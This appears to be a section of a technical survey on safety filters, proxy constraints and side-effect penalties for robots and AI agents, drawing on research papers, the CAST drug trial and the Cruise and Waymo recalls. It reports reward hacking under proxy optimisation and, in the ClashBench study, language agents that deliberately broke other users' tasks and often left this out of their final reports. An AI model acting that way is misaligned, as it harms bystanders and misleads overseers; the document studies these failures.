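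The robot had learned to lift the pan but still could not detect when lifting was necessary. Based on temperatures converted from the reported brightness, the filter with infrared input intervened at about 71°C on average (standard deviation 1.5°C), and the filter with privileged supervision at about 67°C (standard deviation 4°C). Intervening too early only lost some heating time in this task, but the remedy would be less useful where the right action depends on the hidden quantity. The 20 successes in 20 trials are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 20%.

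For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept the model and changed the threshold at which the filter blocks a chunk. They set it with conformal calibration, the method behind the safety margins for vehicles, aiming to let through at most 12% of chunks that would cause a spill. They recorded the predicted spill probability for 50 chunks that did cause one and used the sixth-lowest as the threshold, since $\lfloor 0.12\times 51\rfloor=6$. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Because all 50 chunks caused spills, the 12% target applies to spills specifically, regardless of how many harmless empty bottles there are.

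They then tested each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Model | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: poured |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

The colour-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike, as expected when the images are the same. Under Wan and colleagues' limit, a gate's risk and lost usefulness add up to at least 100% if the bottles are indistinguishable. For the colour-only filter, the sum is 14% + 82% = 96%, within sampling error of that minimum. With touch, the sum is 54%. Calibration reduces spills by refusing more pours, but it adds no information about the bottle. Only with the touch sensor could the filter keep spills low and still allow pours from most empty bottles.

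### When the encoder drops what the camera shows

An encoder can also discard information about a danger that is plainly visible. World models often learn by predicting the next latent state, which does little to preserve features that don't help with prediction. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, used small synthetic images in which a corner patch determined the correct action but changed at random. After training with any of four predictive methods, a classifier could identify the patch from the latent state with only 51–52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Increasing the latent state to 1,024 numbers barely helped. Adding reward labels to 2% of the training steps raised accuracy to 77%, and labelling all of them raised it to 100%. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) describes a related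 failure, in which training can reach its lowest loss even though the encoder has dropped the unstable motions that a controller must correct.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested whether encoders drop information needed for safety, using a simulated ball in a maze. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The camera showed the block in every scene. They compared three encoders and calibrated the safety filter for each to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

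| Encoder | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate, trained only on safety | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target, but the first accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. It could still refuse most other dangerous actions, because the ball's position and speed helped it avoid the walls. A designer should therefore break down a calibrated error rate by the cause of the danger.

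Mootz and colleagues also show how a poor latent state forces a filter to refuse safe actions. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. To accept none of the recorded dangerous actions, the filter must refuse every action in any cell that contains one, including the safe ones. With 100 groups of latent states, it had to refuse 96–97% of safe actions with the world model's own encoder and 44–46% with the separate one. The filters in the table refused fewer safe actions because they could distinguish actions within a cell and were allowed to miss some dangerous ones.

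Paired scenes also help a designer choose a remedy. If the images differ but the latent states do not, the designer can retrain the encoder or add a second one. If the images are also the same, as with the full and empty bottles, the robot needs another source of information.

### Warning signs that may not appear

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that a quantity missing from a learned model need not cause prediction errors at run time. In one example, a cart balances a pole and must stay on a track that extends 2 m either side of its centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position and speed. The pole's motion does not depend on those, so the model can predict the latent state perfectly. In two runs with identical latent states throughout, the carts left opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds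 and the other after 9.0. No monitor that receives only the latent states and the control inputs can tell these runs apart.

Mootz and colleagues also point out that mutual information does not account for how the missing quantity changes over time. A fixed safety margin can cover a quantity that varies within known limits, but no margin is large enough if the quantity can grow without limit and safety keeps getting worse as it grows.

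Another possible warning sign is disagreement among several networks trained to make the same prediction. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks still agreed on the wrong prediction, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead compared each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image. Their filter became more pessimistic as recent errors grew, and it steered the car away in time. This method works only if the error affects the observed latent state, and in the cart example it does not.

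Disagreement between the networks can even fall as predictions get worse. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that long predictions can drift towards familiar latent states, where the networks agree although the real system is doing something else. Warning signals are more useful when the problem is a lack of training data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found three signals that predict errors in rarely visited situations, and used them to choose what data to collect next. Collecting more colour images of closed bottles, however, would not help with the rice.

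Kim and colleagues tested two tasks on one robot, and they could measure the hidden quantity in both. The infrared camera supplied the temperature labels, and they knew which bottles they had filled. The information score needs these kinds of labels, and privileged supervision needs a training sensor that responds to the hidden quantity. If nobody can measure the quantity even in the laboratory, neither method can be used.

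## Choose a proxy constraint and bound its error

Many systems run with no sensor for the hidden quantity and no reliable belief about it. The designer then limits a proxy cost and needs to know how much true harm that limit still allows. Write $c(x)$ for the true cost in situation $x$, which includes the hidden state and the agent's action, $\hat c(x)$ for the proxy cost and $g(x)=c(x)-\hat c(x)$ for the proxy gap. Averaging over the situations that arise under a policy $\pi$ gives

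$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat c]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[g].$$

The identity follows from the definition of the gap, but all three averages must be taken under the same policy, which here is the one the designer deploys. The designer can compute the average proxy cost from the system's logs, and the constraint keeps that cost low. Estimating the average gap requires independent measurements, which before deployment usually come from an older policy, such as human operators or last year's software. Validating the proxy on these measurements therefore bounds the gap only under the old policy, although the harm depends on the gap under the new one.

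### From old behaviour to new

Suppose a warehouse robot must not hurt anyone, and its proxy constraint limits how often its bumper registers a contact. Auditors watch video of the old controller's runs and find that in 0.2% of them somebody was hurt although the bumper registered nothing, for instance by a falling box. A new controller may bring about such situations more often. If it visits no situation more than $\rho$ times as often as the old one, then

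$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g]\le\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g^+]\le\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[g^+],\qquad g^+=\max(g,0).$$

Each situation with undercounted harm adds at most $\rho$ times as much to the average as it did before. With $\rho=50$, the 0.2% can grow to 10%. A controller trained for speed could come close to this worst case if stacking boxes carelessly saves time.

The bound uses only the positive part of the gap because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the bumper misses an injury in 0.2% of runs and gives a false alarm in another 0.2%, the average gap is zero. The new controller may avoid the false alarms but still cause the injuries that the bumper misses.

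A designer can sometimes calculate $\rho$ without observing the hidden state. If only the policy changes, the probabilities of everything the world does are the same under both policies and cancel out. For a whole run, this leaves

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{run})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{run})}=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)} .$$

Small changes in how a controller makes each decision can compound over many decisions. A controller that is at most 10% more likely than the old one to choose any given action can still be about 50 times as likely to produce a particular sequence of 41 decisions. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the proxy included the price of insulin. The new policy tended to give only slightly less insulin than the old one at each moment, but glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy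 range.

The calculation no longer works if the world changes too, for instance if the warehouse hires more staff. No finite $\rho$ exists if the new policy does something the old one never did.

The larger $\rho$ is, the more audited runs of the old controller are needed. To show with 95% confidence that the new controller's undercounted harm is below 1% when $\rho=50$, auditors must show that the old controller's was below 0.02%. That takes about 15,000 audited runs with no missed injuries. If they audit the new controller directly, about 300 such runs are enough, but those runs put people in the warehouse at risk.

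### Picking the best of many actions

Selection alone can produce a large $\rho$. Suppose a system samples $N$ actions that pass the proxy constraint and carries out the one with the highest task score. If 1% of passing actions are harmful and these always score higher than harmless ones, the system picks a harmful action whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^N$.

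| Actions sampled | Probability of a harmful pick | Bound from $\rho=N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100% |

This procedure can pick an action only if it is in the sample, so it picks no action more than $N$ times as often as a single random draw would. The change-of-policy bound is close to the true figure for 10 samples and useless for 100. The proxy is equally accurate in every row.

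The example assumes the worst relation between harm and task score. If the two are unrelated, the probability stays at 1% for any $N$, and if harmful actions score lower, selection makes the system safer. A designer should therefore check whether the actions that the proxy wrongly passes tend to score well. They often do when a precaution takes time or effort, because skipping it improves the score.

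Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version for language models that sample $N$ answers and return the one a learned reward model rates highest. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers. Their upper bound on the loss compared with a good policy has two parts. One shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. But a larger sample also contains more answers that the reward model overrates, so the other part grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. They show that for some problems the loss does grow at this rate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with $N$ and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high.

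The sample size at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the question, and the designer may have no way to find it. Huang and colleagues therefore separate the amount of sampling from the strength of selection. Their method returns answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, no answer becomes more than roughly 10 times as likely as before, however many answers the system samples. The designer in effect sets $\rho$ by choosing $\beta$.

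*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is an older and simpler way to do this. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution, such as what human operators do, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times, so $\rho=1/q$. An undercounted harm of 0.2% can grow to 2% in the top tenth and to 20% in the top hundredth.

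Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that if the part of the reward that the proxy leaves out can be positive or negative without limit, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee, because large hidden benefits in the demonstrations can mask large hidden losses. Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot received a proxy reward for leaning forward, and a standard learning algorithm made it lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the standard algorithm on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better on the hopping task, with $q=0.01$, and somewhat worse on the other two.

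*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that nobody has explained where the trusted distribution comes from, and that lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The selection example, where the highest-scoring 1% of actions are harmful, follows this pattern. A quantilizer picks a harmful action 10% of the time at $q=0.1$, half the time at $q=0.02$ and every time at $q=0.01$, while its task score keeps improving.

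### When the proxy leaves something out

The gap can grow much further if nothing limits the optimisation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, such as a video site's revenue and its users' well-being. More of any attribute is better, but they all depend on a limited shared resource. A robot keeps optimising a fixed proxy that covers only some of the attributes.

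Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise its score.

Their example is a content recommendation site with four attributes: advertising revenue $A$, engagement quality $B$, diversity $C$ and community well-being $D$. The value to the designer is the sum of the four, and the resource limit is $A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2\le100$. Suppose the site starts at $A=B=1$ and $C=D=7$, no attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy is $A+B$.

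| Stage | $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. A validation study that ended halfway would have shown the two improving together.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. For each level of value, the achievable states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. An omitted harm is less dangerous if it cannot get much worse or doesn't compete with the task for anything. The result also depends on the proxy staying fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain from the robot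 if they update the proxy at regular intervals, and they cite limits on the robot's side effects as another remedy.

Listing every attribute is not sufficient either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents whose objectives include all the right attributes and finds conditions under which a proxy can still lead to catastrophe.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

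Laidlaw and colleagues prove what a designer can guarantee when the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ under a base policy. Harm counts as negative reward. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the new policy's improvements over the base policy, each in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

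The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the new policy's situations differ from the old policy's. It equals the frequency ratio averaged under the new policy, minus 1, so it is at most $\rho-1$. Suppose $r=0.8$ and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2=1$, the true reward improves by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$ standard deviations. If $\chi^2=4$, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

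The theorem suggests subtracting a penalty for $\chi^2$ during training. The table shows the true reward under two penalties in three of the paper's simulators, where values closer to zero are better. One penalty applies to changes in the policy's actions, and the other applies to changes in the resulting situations and actions.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
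|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic simulator, the unpenalised policy raised average speed by parking automated cars on the on-ramps. The cars behind them never got onto the highway, so traffic there moved freely. The penalty on situations prevented this in training. However, the table reports each method at its best penalty strength, and finding that strength requires the true reward. The theorem recommends a strength based on $r$, but calculating $r$ also requires true rewards under the base policy.

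Language model developers use learned proxies of this kind for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the standard method, Safe RLHF, in which one network learns to score helpfulness from human labels and another learns a cost for harmfulness. Training maximises the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the average learned cost. That limit covers only the proxy term in the identity at the start of this section.

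*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on the average with one that holds with high probability. But its experiments count an answer as harmful when the trained cost model scores it above zero, so they test whether the method controls the proxy and do not measure the gap between the proxy and actual harm.

Safe RLHF limits the gap indirectly, through a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. That penalty grows with the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, so an answer that is now 50 times as likely counts 1.7 times as much as one that is 10 times as likely. Under $\chi^2$ it counts about five times as much. In a language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered this reward from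 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied proxies for decades. Waiting for patients to die or recover makes trials slow, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. In the 1980s, one surrogate was the number of premature heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with many of them had a higher risk of sudden death, and several drugs suppressed these heartbeats.

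The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether those drugs also prevented deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and found one that suppressed irregular heartbeats in 1,727 of them. The trial then randomly assigned only these patients to receive either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. The table shows the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of 10 months.

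| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Death from arrhythmia or cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The drugs multiplied the death rate by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

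Every patient in the comparison had already passed the proxy test, so a better heart monitor would not have revealed the harm. Counting deaths provided the independent measurement, but the placebo group was just as necessary because some patients die after a heart attack anyway. The earlier data described people whose hearts beat regularly without these drugs. It included no one whose heartbeat was regular because of encainide, so $\rho$ was infinite and the change-of-policy bound would have given no protection.

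The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a strict criterion for surrogates in the same year, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once one knows the history of the surrogate $S$, the treatment $Z$ must give no further information about the true outcome $Y$:

$$\Pr(Y\mid S,Z)=\Pr(Y\mid S).$$

For a proxy constraint, Prentice's standard requires that a given proxy reading imply the same risk of harm whichever controller produced it. If this holds, the designer can apply the old controller's harm rate for each reading to the new controller. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard "very high, and probably unrealistic".

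A weaker relation does not guarantee even the direction of the effect. *Criteria for surrogate end points* defines the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate improves the true outcome, and the treatment nevertheless makes the true outcome worse. Suppose a designer uses a warehouse robot's average speed as a proxy for injuries. The proxy can mislead in several ways:

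- A new controller slows the robot by giving it heavier loads, which make each collision worse.
- Slow robots had a good record only because they worked in quiet warehouses, so slowing a robot in a busy one achieves less than the data suggest.
- The controller drives much more slowly in empty aisles and slightly faster in crowded ones. Average speed falls and injuries rise, although driving more slowly is safer in every aisle.

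In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out that only the old study, which measured both the surrogate and the outcome, lets researchers check the conditions that rule out the paradox. They propose asking how much the relation between the two would have to change before the new treatment did harm. Their method generates many relations close to the old one and calculates the treatment's effect under each.

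A designer can do a simple version by hand. Suppose the old controller triggered an alarm in 10% of runs, and harm occurred in 5% of runs with an alarm and 0.2% of runs without one, for an overall harm rate of 0.68%. The new controller triggers an alarm in 2% of runs. If the harm rates with and without an alarm stay the same, its overall harm rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.3%. But if the harm rate in runs without an alarm has risen from 0.2% to 0.59%, the new controller is no safer than the old one. A threefold rise is well within what a $\rho$ of 50 allows, so the fall in alarms is weak evidence of safety.

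### Conservative proxies and small steps

Surrogates can also work. Hsiao and colleagues recount that US regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. Patients would have waited longer for the drug if regulators had first required data on deaths. Regulators also approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brain, but it turned out not to help patients.

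The safest kind of proxy overstates harm in every situation. If $\hat c(x)\ge c(x)$ for all $x$ that the system can reach, the gap is never positive, and

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat c]\le d$$

for every policy that meets the limit $d$. The designer then needs no estimate of $\rho$, and strong optimisation cannot turn the proxy's errors into undetected violations. If the proxy understates harm by at most a known amount $m$, tightening the limit to $d-m$ has the same effect.

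For the pan of wax, a timer could serve as such a proxy. If the wax starts at 20°C and the hotplate can heat it by at most 2°C per second, lifting the pan within 26 seconds keeps the wax from exceeding 72°C, whatever the camera shows. If the hotplate usually heats the wax by only 1°C per second, the wax will usually have reached only 46°C after 26 seconds, and the task may fail. The 72°C bound depends on the maximum heating rate, so it no longer holds if someone installs a stronger hotplate.

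A learned cost is harder to make conservative. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a network to overestimate the risk of failure, and notes that a safety inequality for policy updates still holds when the overestimate replaces the true value. But the training method controls the overestimate only on average, so the network can still underestimate the risk in some situations, and a new policy may visit those situations more often.

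Without a conservative proxy, the designer can still keep the gap small by changing the policy only slightly. With $\rho=1.5$, an undercounted harm of 0.2% grows to at most 0.3%. The designer can make a larger change in steps, auditing after each one. If no version more than doubles the frequency of any situation, its undercounted harm is at most twice the previous version's. Six such steps can make a situation up to 64 times as frequent, and the designer can stop or revise the proxy as soon as an audit shows the gap growing. Each audit has to be large, since telling a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4% takes several thousand runs.

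## Protect bystanders the agent cannot see or ask

A designer rarely knows who will be near a system when it runs, or what would harm them, so researchers have proposed general proxies for the welfare of bystanders. Most limit how much the agent changes the world, on the assumption that an agent that changes little will hurt few people.

### Penalties for changing the world

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

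$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

The *baseline* $s'$ is a state for comparison, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big),\qquad R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

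Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$. If $\gamma_r=1$, $R$ is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the model. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs a larger penalty than breaking one, because it puts more states out of reach.

The choice of baseline affects how the agent treats people nearby. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty counts an eaten dish as a loss, so the agent takes the food off the belt before the customer can eat it. A baseline in which the agent never acted avoids this, but an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the belt may then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues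 avoid both problems by using a baseline in which the agent skipped only its last action. They simulate what happens next with and without that action to catch delayed effects.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead. For each auxiliary goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest total reward the agent could still earn after taking action $a$. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises

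$$\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so an agent has less reason to dodge being switched off. The auxiliary goals can be random, and in small test grids as few as five sufficed.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a later method that rewards the agent for leaving future tasks possible. The method draws these tasks from all possible goal states. The agent gets the full reward for a task if it could complete it at least as well as a reference agent that had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. When each action has only one possible outcome, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

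The 2020 paper also shows that comparing only with the last step can miss a delayed harm. An agent opens the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for opening the door, but a broken vase is then the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Comparing with a run in which the agent never left the house gives it an incentive to close the door, but can also bring back the problem of the vase on the belt.

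### When the state leaves the bystander out

All these penalties compare states, so they register only what the states describe. Suppose a robot has to carry goods from A to B. A worker is standing on the short route and the robot would injure them, while a longer route is clear. If the state records the robot's position and whether the worker is hurt, there are four possible states. With $\gamma_r=1$, all four are reachable from the baseline, in which the robot waits at A and the worker is unhurt. After the robot takes the short route, the two states with an unhurt worker are out of reach, so

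$$d_{RR}=\tfrac14(1+1+0+0)=0.5 .$$

If the state records only the robot's position, there are two states, A and B. The robot can always travel between them, so the penalty is zero.

| What the state records | Penalty, short route | Penalty, long route |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position and worker's condition | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robot's position only | 0 | 0 |

The same argument works for any model. Suppose the true state is $(x,w)$, where the agent's model contains $x$ and omits $w$, the bystander's condition. If an action changes only $w$, the agent and the baseline have the same $x$, so every term in the sum is $R(x;s)-R(x;s)=0$, and a larger $\beta$ doesn't help because it multiplies zero.

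Adding more random goals to attainable utility preservation doesn't protect the worker either. Each goal is a function of the same incomplete state, which leaves the worker out. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent can preserve the right objective without knowing what it is, but this cannot work when the objective depends on something missing from the agent's states. Their test grids include a pacing human whom the agent can bump into, but the agent's model includes that human's position.

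*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) makes the related objection that existing impact measures require observable states, which makes them hard to apply to advanced agents in open-ended environments.

If the model includes the worker but the sensors do not show where the worker is, a designer could average the penalty over the agent's belief. With a 10% chance that the worker is standing on the short route, the expected penalty is 0.05, and with $\beta=100$ the robot would give up as much as 5 in reward to take a detour. Like shields and particles, this protects only the people the designer thought to include.

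### Give other people's prospects a weight

Limiting change is an indirect way to protect people, since some changes are welcome. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead give the agent credit for how well others can do after it has finished. When its task ends in state $s'$, its reward for the last step is

$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s').$$

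Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward. Each $V$ is a possible account of how much somebody could gain from state $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own interests and everyone else's, respectively.

The agent does not have to observe the people it provides for, because the designer can supply $P(V)$ in advance. In a simulated workshop with a single key, an agent with $\alpha_2$ above zero returns the key for a colleague who arrives after the agent leaves.

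Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested two agents working at the same time, using a version of the formula based on the other agent's rewards. The results below are for $\alpha_1=1$.

| Weight on the other agent | Behaviour | Own reward | Other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on the way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

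The lower threshold is 1/90 because returning the key reduces the agent's own reward by 1 and prevents a loss of 90 for the other agent. If the agent gives the other agent's reward any more weight than that, it does better by returning the key. Even a little concern for others is therefore enough to justify a precaution that takes little from the agent and prevents a large harm.

Averaging gives a rare bystander less protection. If a colleague needed the key on only one shift in a hundred, returning it would save 0.9 on average, and an agent with a weight of 1 would keep it. The paper also describes a worst-case version, which uses the lowest value among all accounts with a probability above zero. An agent using this version would return the key even if a colleague was very unlikely to need it.

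The main difficulty is obtaining a realistic $P(V)$, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to do so. Each $V$ also depends on the agent's description of the state, so the method still cannot account for a bystander missing from that description. Choosing the weights also means deciding whose interests come first. In one example, an agent that gives a gardener a high weight builds a fence around the garden, which forces a third agent to take a longer path.

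### Agents that could notice the bystander

Including the bystander in the model does not protect them if the agent's objective ignores them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user on a small grid that also contained a bystander with its own goals. They measured the bystander's *empowerment*, which is the mutual information between its next three actions and the state that follows. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment than it would with an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of 100 generated layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

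| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would not have helped the user. A penalty measured against doing nothing would be zero in that case.

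Training the assistant on the sum of both parties' empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward, and it requires knowing what actions each bystander can take.

Language-model agents show a similar pattern on real software. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task that needed a resource another task was already using, such as a graphics processor or a meeting room. It tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are no longer the strongest available. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and made the other one fail. The lowest rate for any combination of model and software was 25.2%.

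In these tests, the agent often cannot see who owns the other task or whether the owner would allow the agent to stop it, and it can find out only by asking. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered anyway. Even when agents reported the conflict, they stopped and left the decision to the user only 19.4% of the time. Asking agents in one sentence to avoid affecting existing work reduced deliberate interference by about 7 percentage points, to 49.9%.

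The agents' reports did not reliably reveal the damage. Xie and colleagues audited runs in which an agent had deliberately interfered and succeeded, and in 31.9% of them the final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. A separate check of the other task's health revealed the failure.

Teaching agents what to avoid may not teach them to ask for clarification. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small tool-using agents on negative examples, then gave them new tasks in which the contact was ambiguous. No version learned to ask which contact was meant.

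### The Cruise collision

The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 was acting on a model of its surroundings that did not include her. Its software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, which can be sensible after a side impact because it clears the lane.

Exponent found that the lidar had lost her but a side camera still showed her legs. The system had the evidence and misread it, so better software could have prevented the dragging without a new sensor.

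A belief about hidden states could have helped even without those images. If a person was in front of the car before an impact and no sensor detects them afterwards, they may be underneath it. Let $p$ be the probability of that, and suppose dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives. If blocking the lane counts as 1 unit of harm, pulling over has an expected harm of $1{,}000p$, so the car should stay put whenever $p$ exceeds 0.1%. Cruise's recall addressed this choice between pulling over and staying put.

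None of the side-effect penalties alone would have prevented the manoeuvre. The state included no pedestrian, so pulling over changed little except the car's position.

People could see the dragging in the car's video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed Cruise's response for the company, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff knew about the dragging before they met regulators the next day. The staff did not mention it in those meetings and relied on playing the video, but poor internet connections disrupted the playback.

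### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. A driver cannot always see whether a child is about to step out from behind the bus, so the law treats every such stop as dangerous, as a conservative proxy.

In September 2025, a software release caused Waymo's driverless cars to start breaking this rule. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars slowed or stopped for a bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars had responded to the bus correctly at first, so this failure too came from misreading the evidence.

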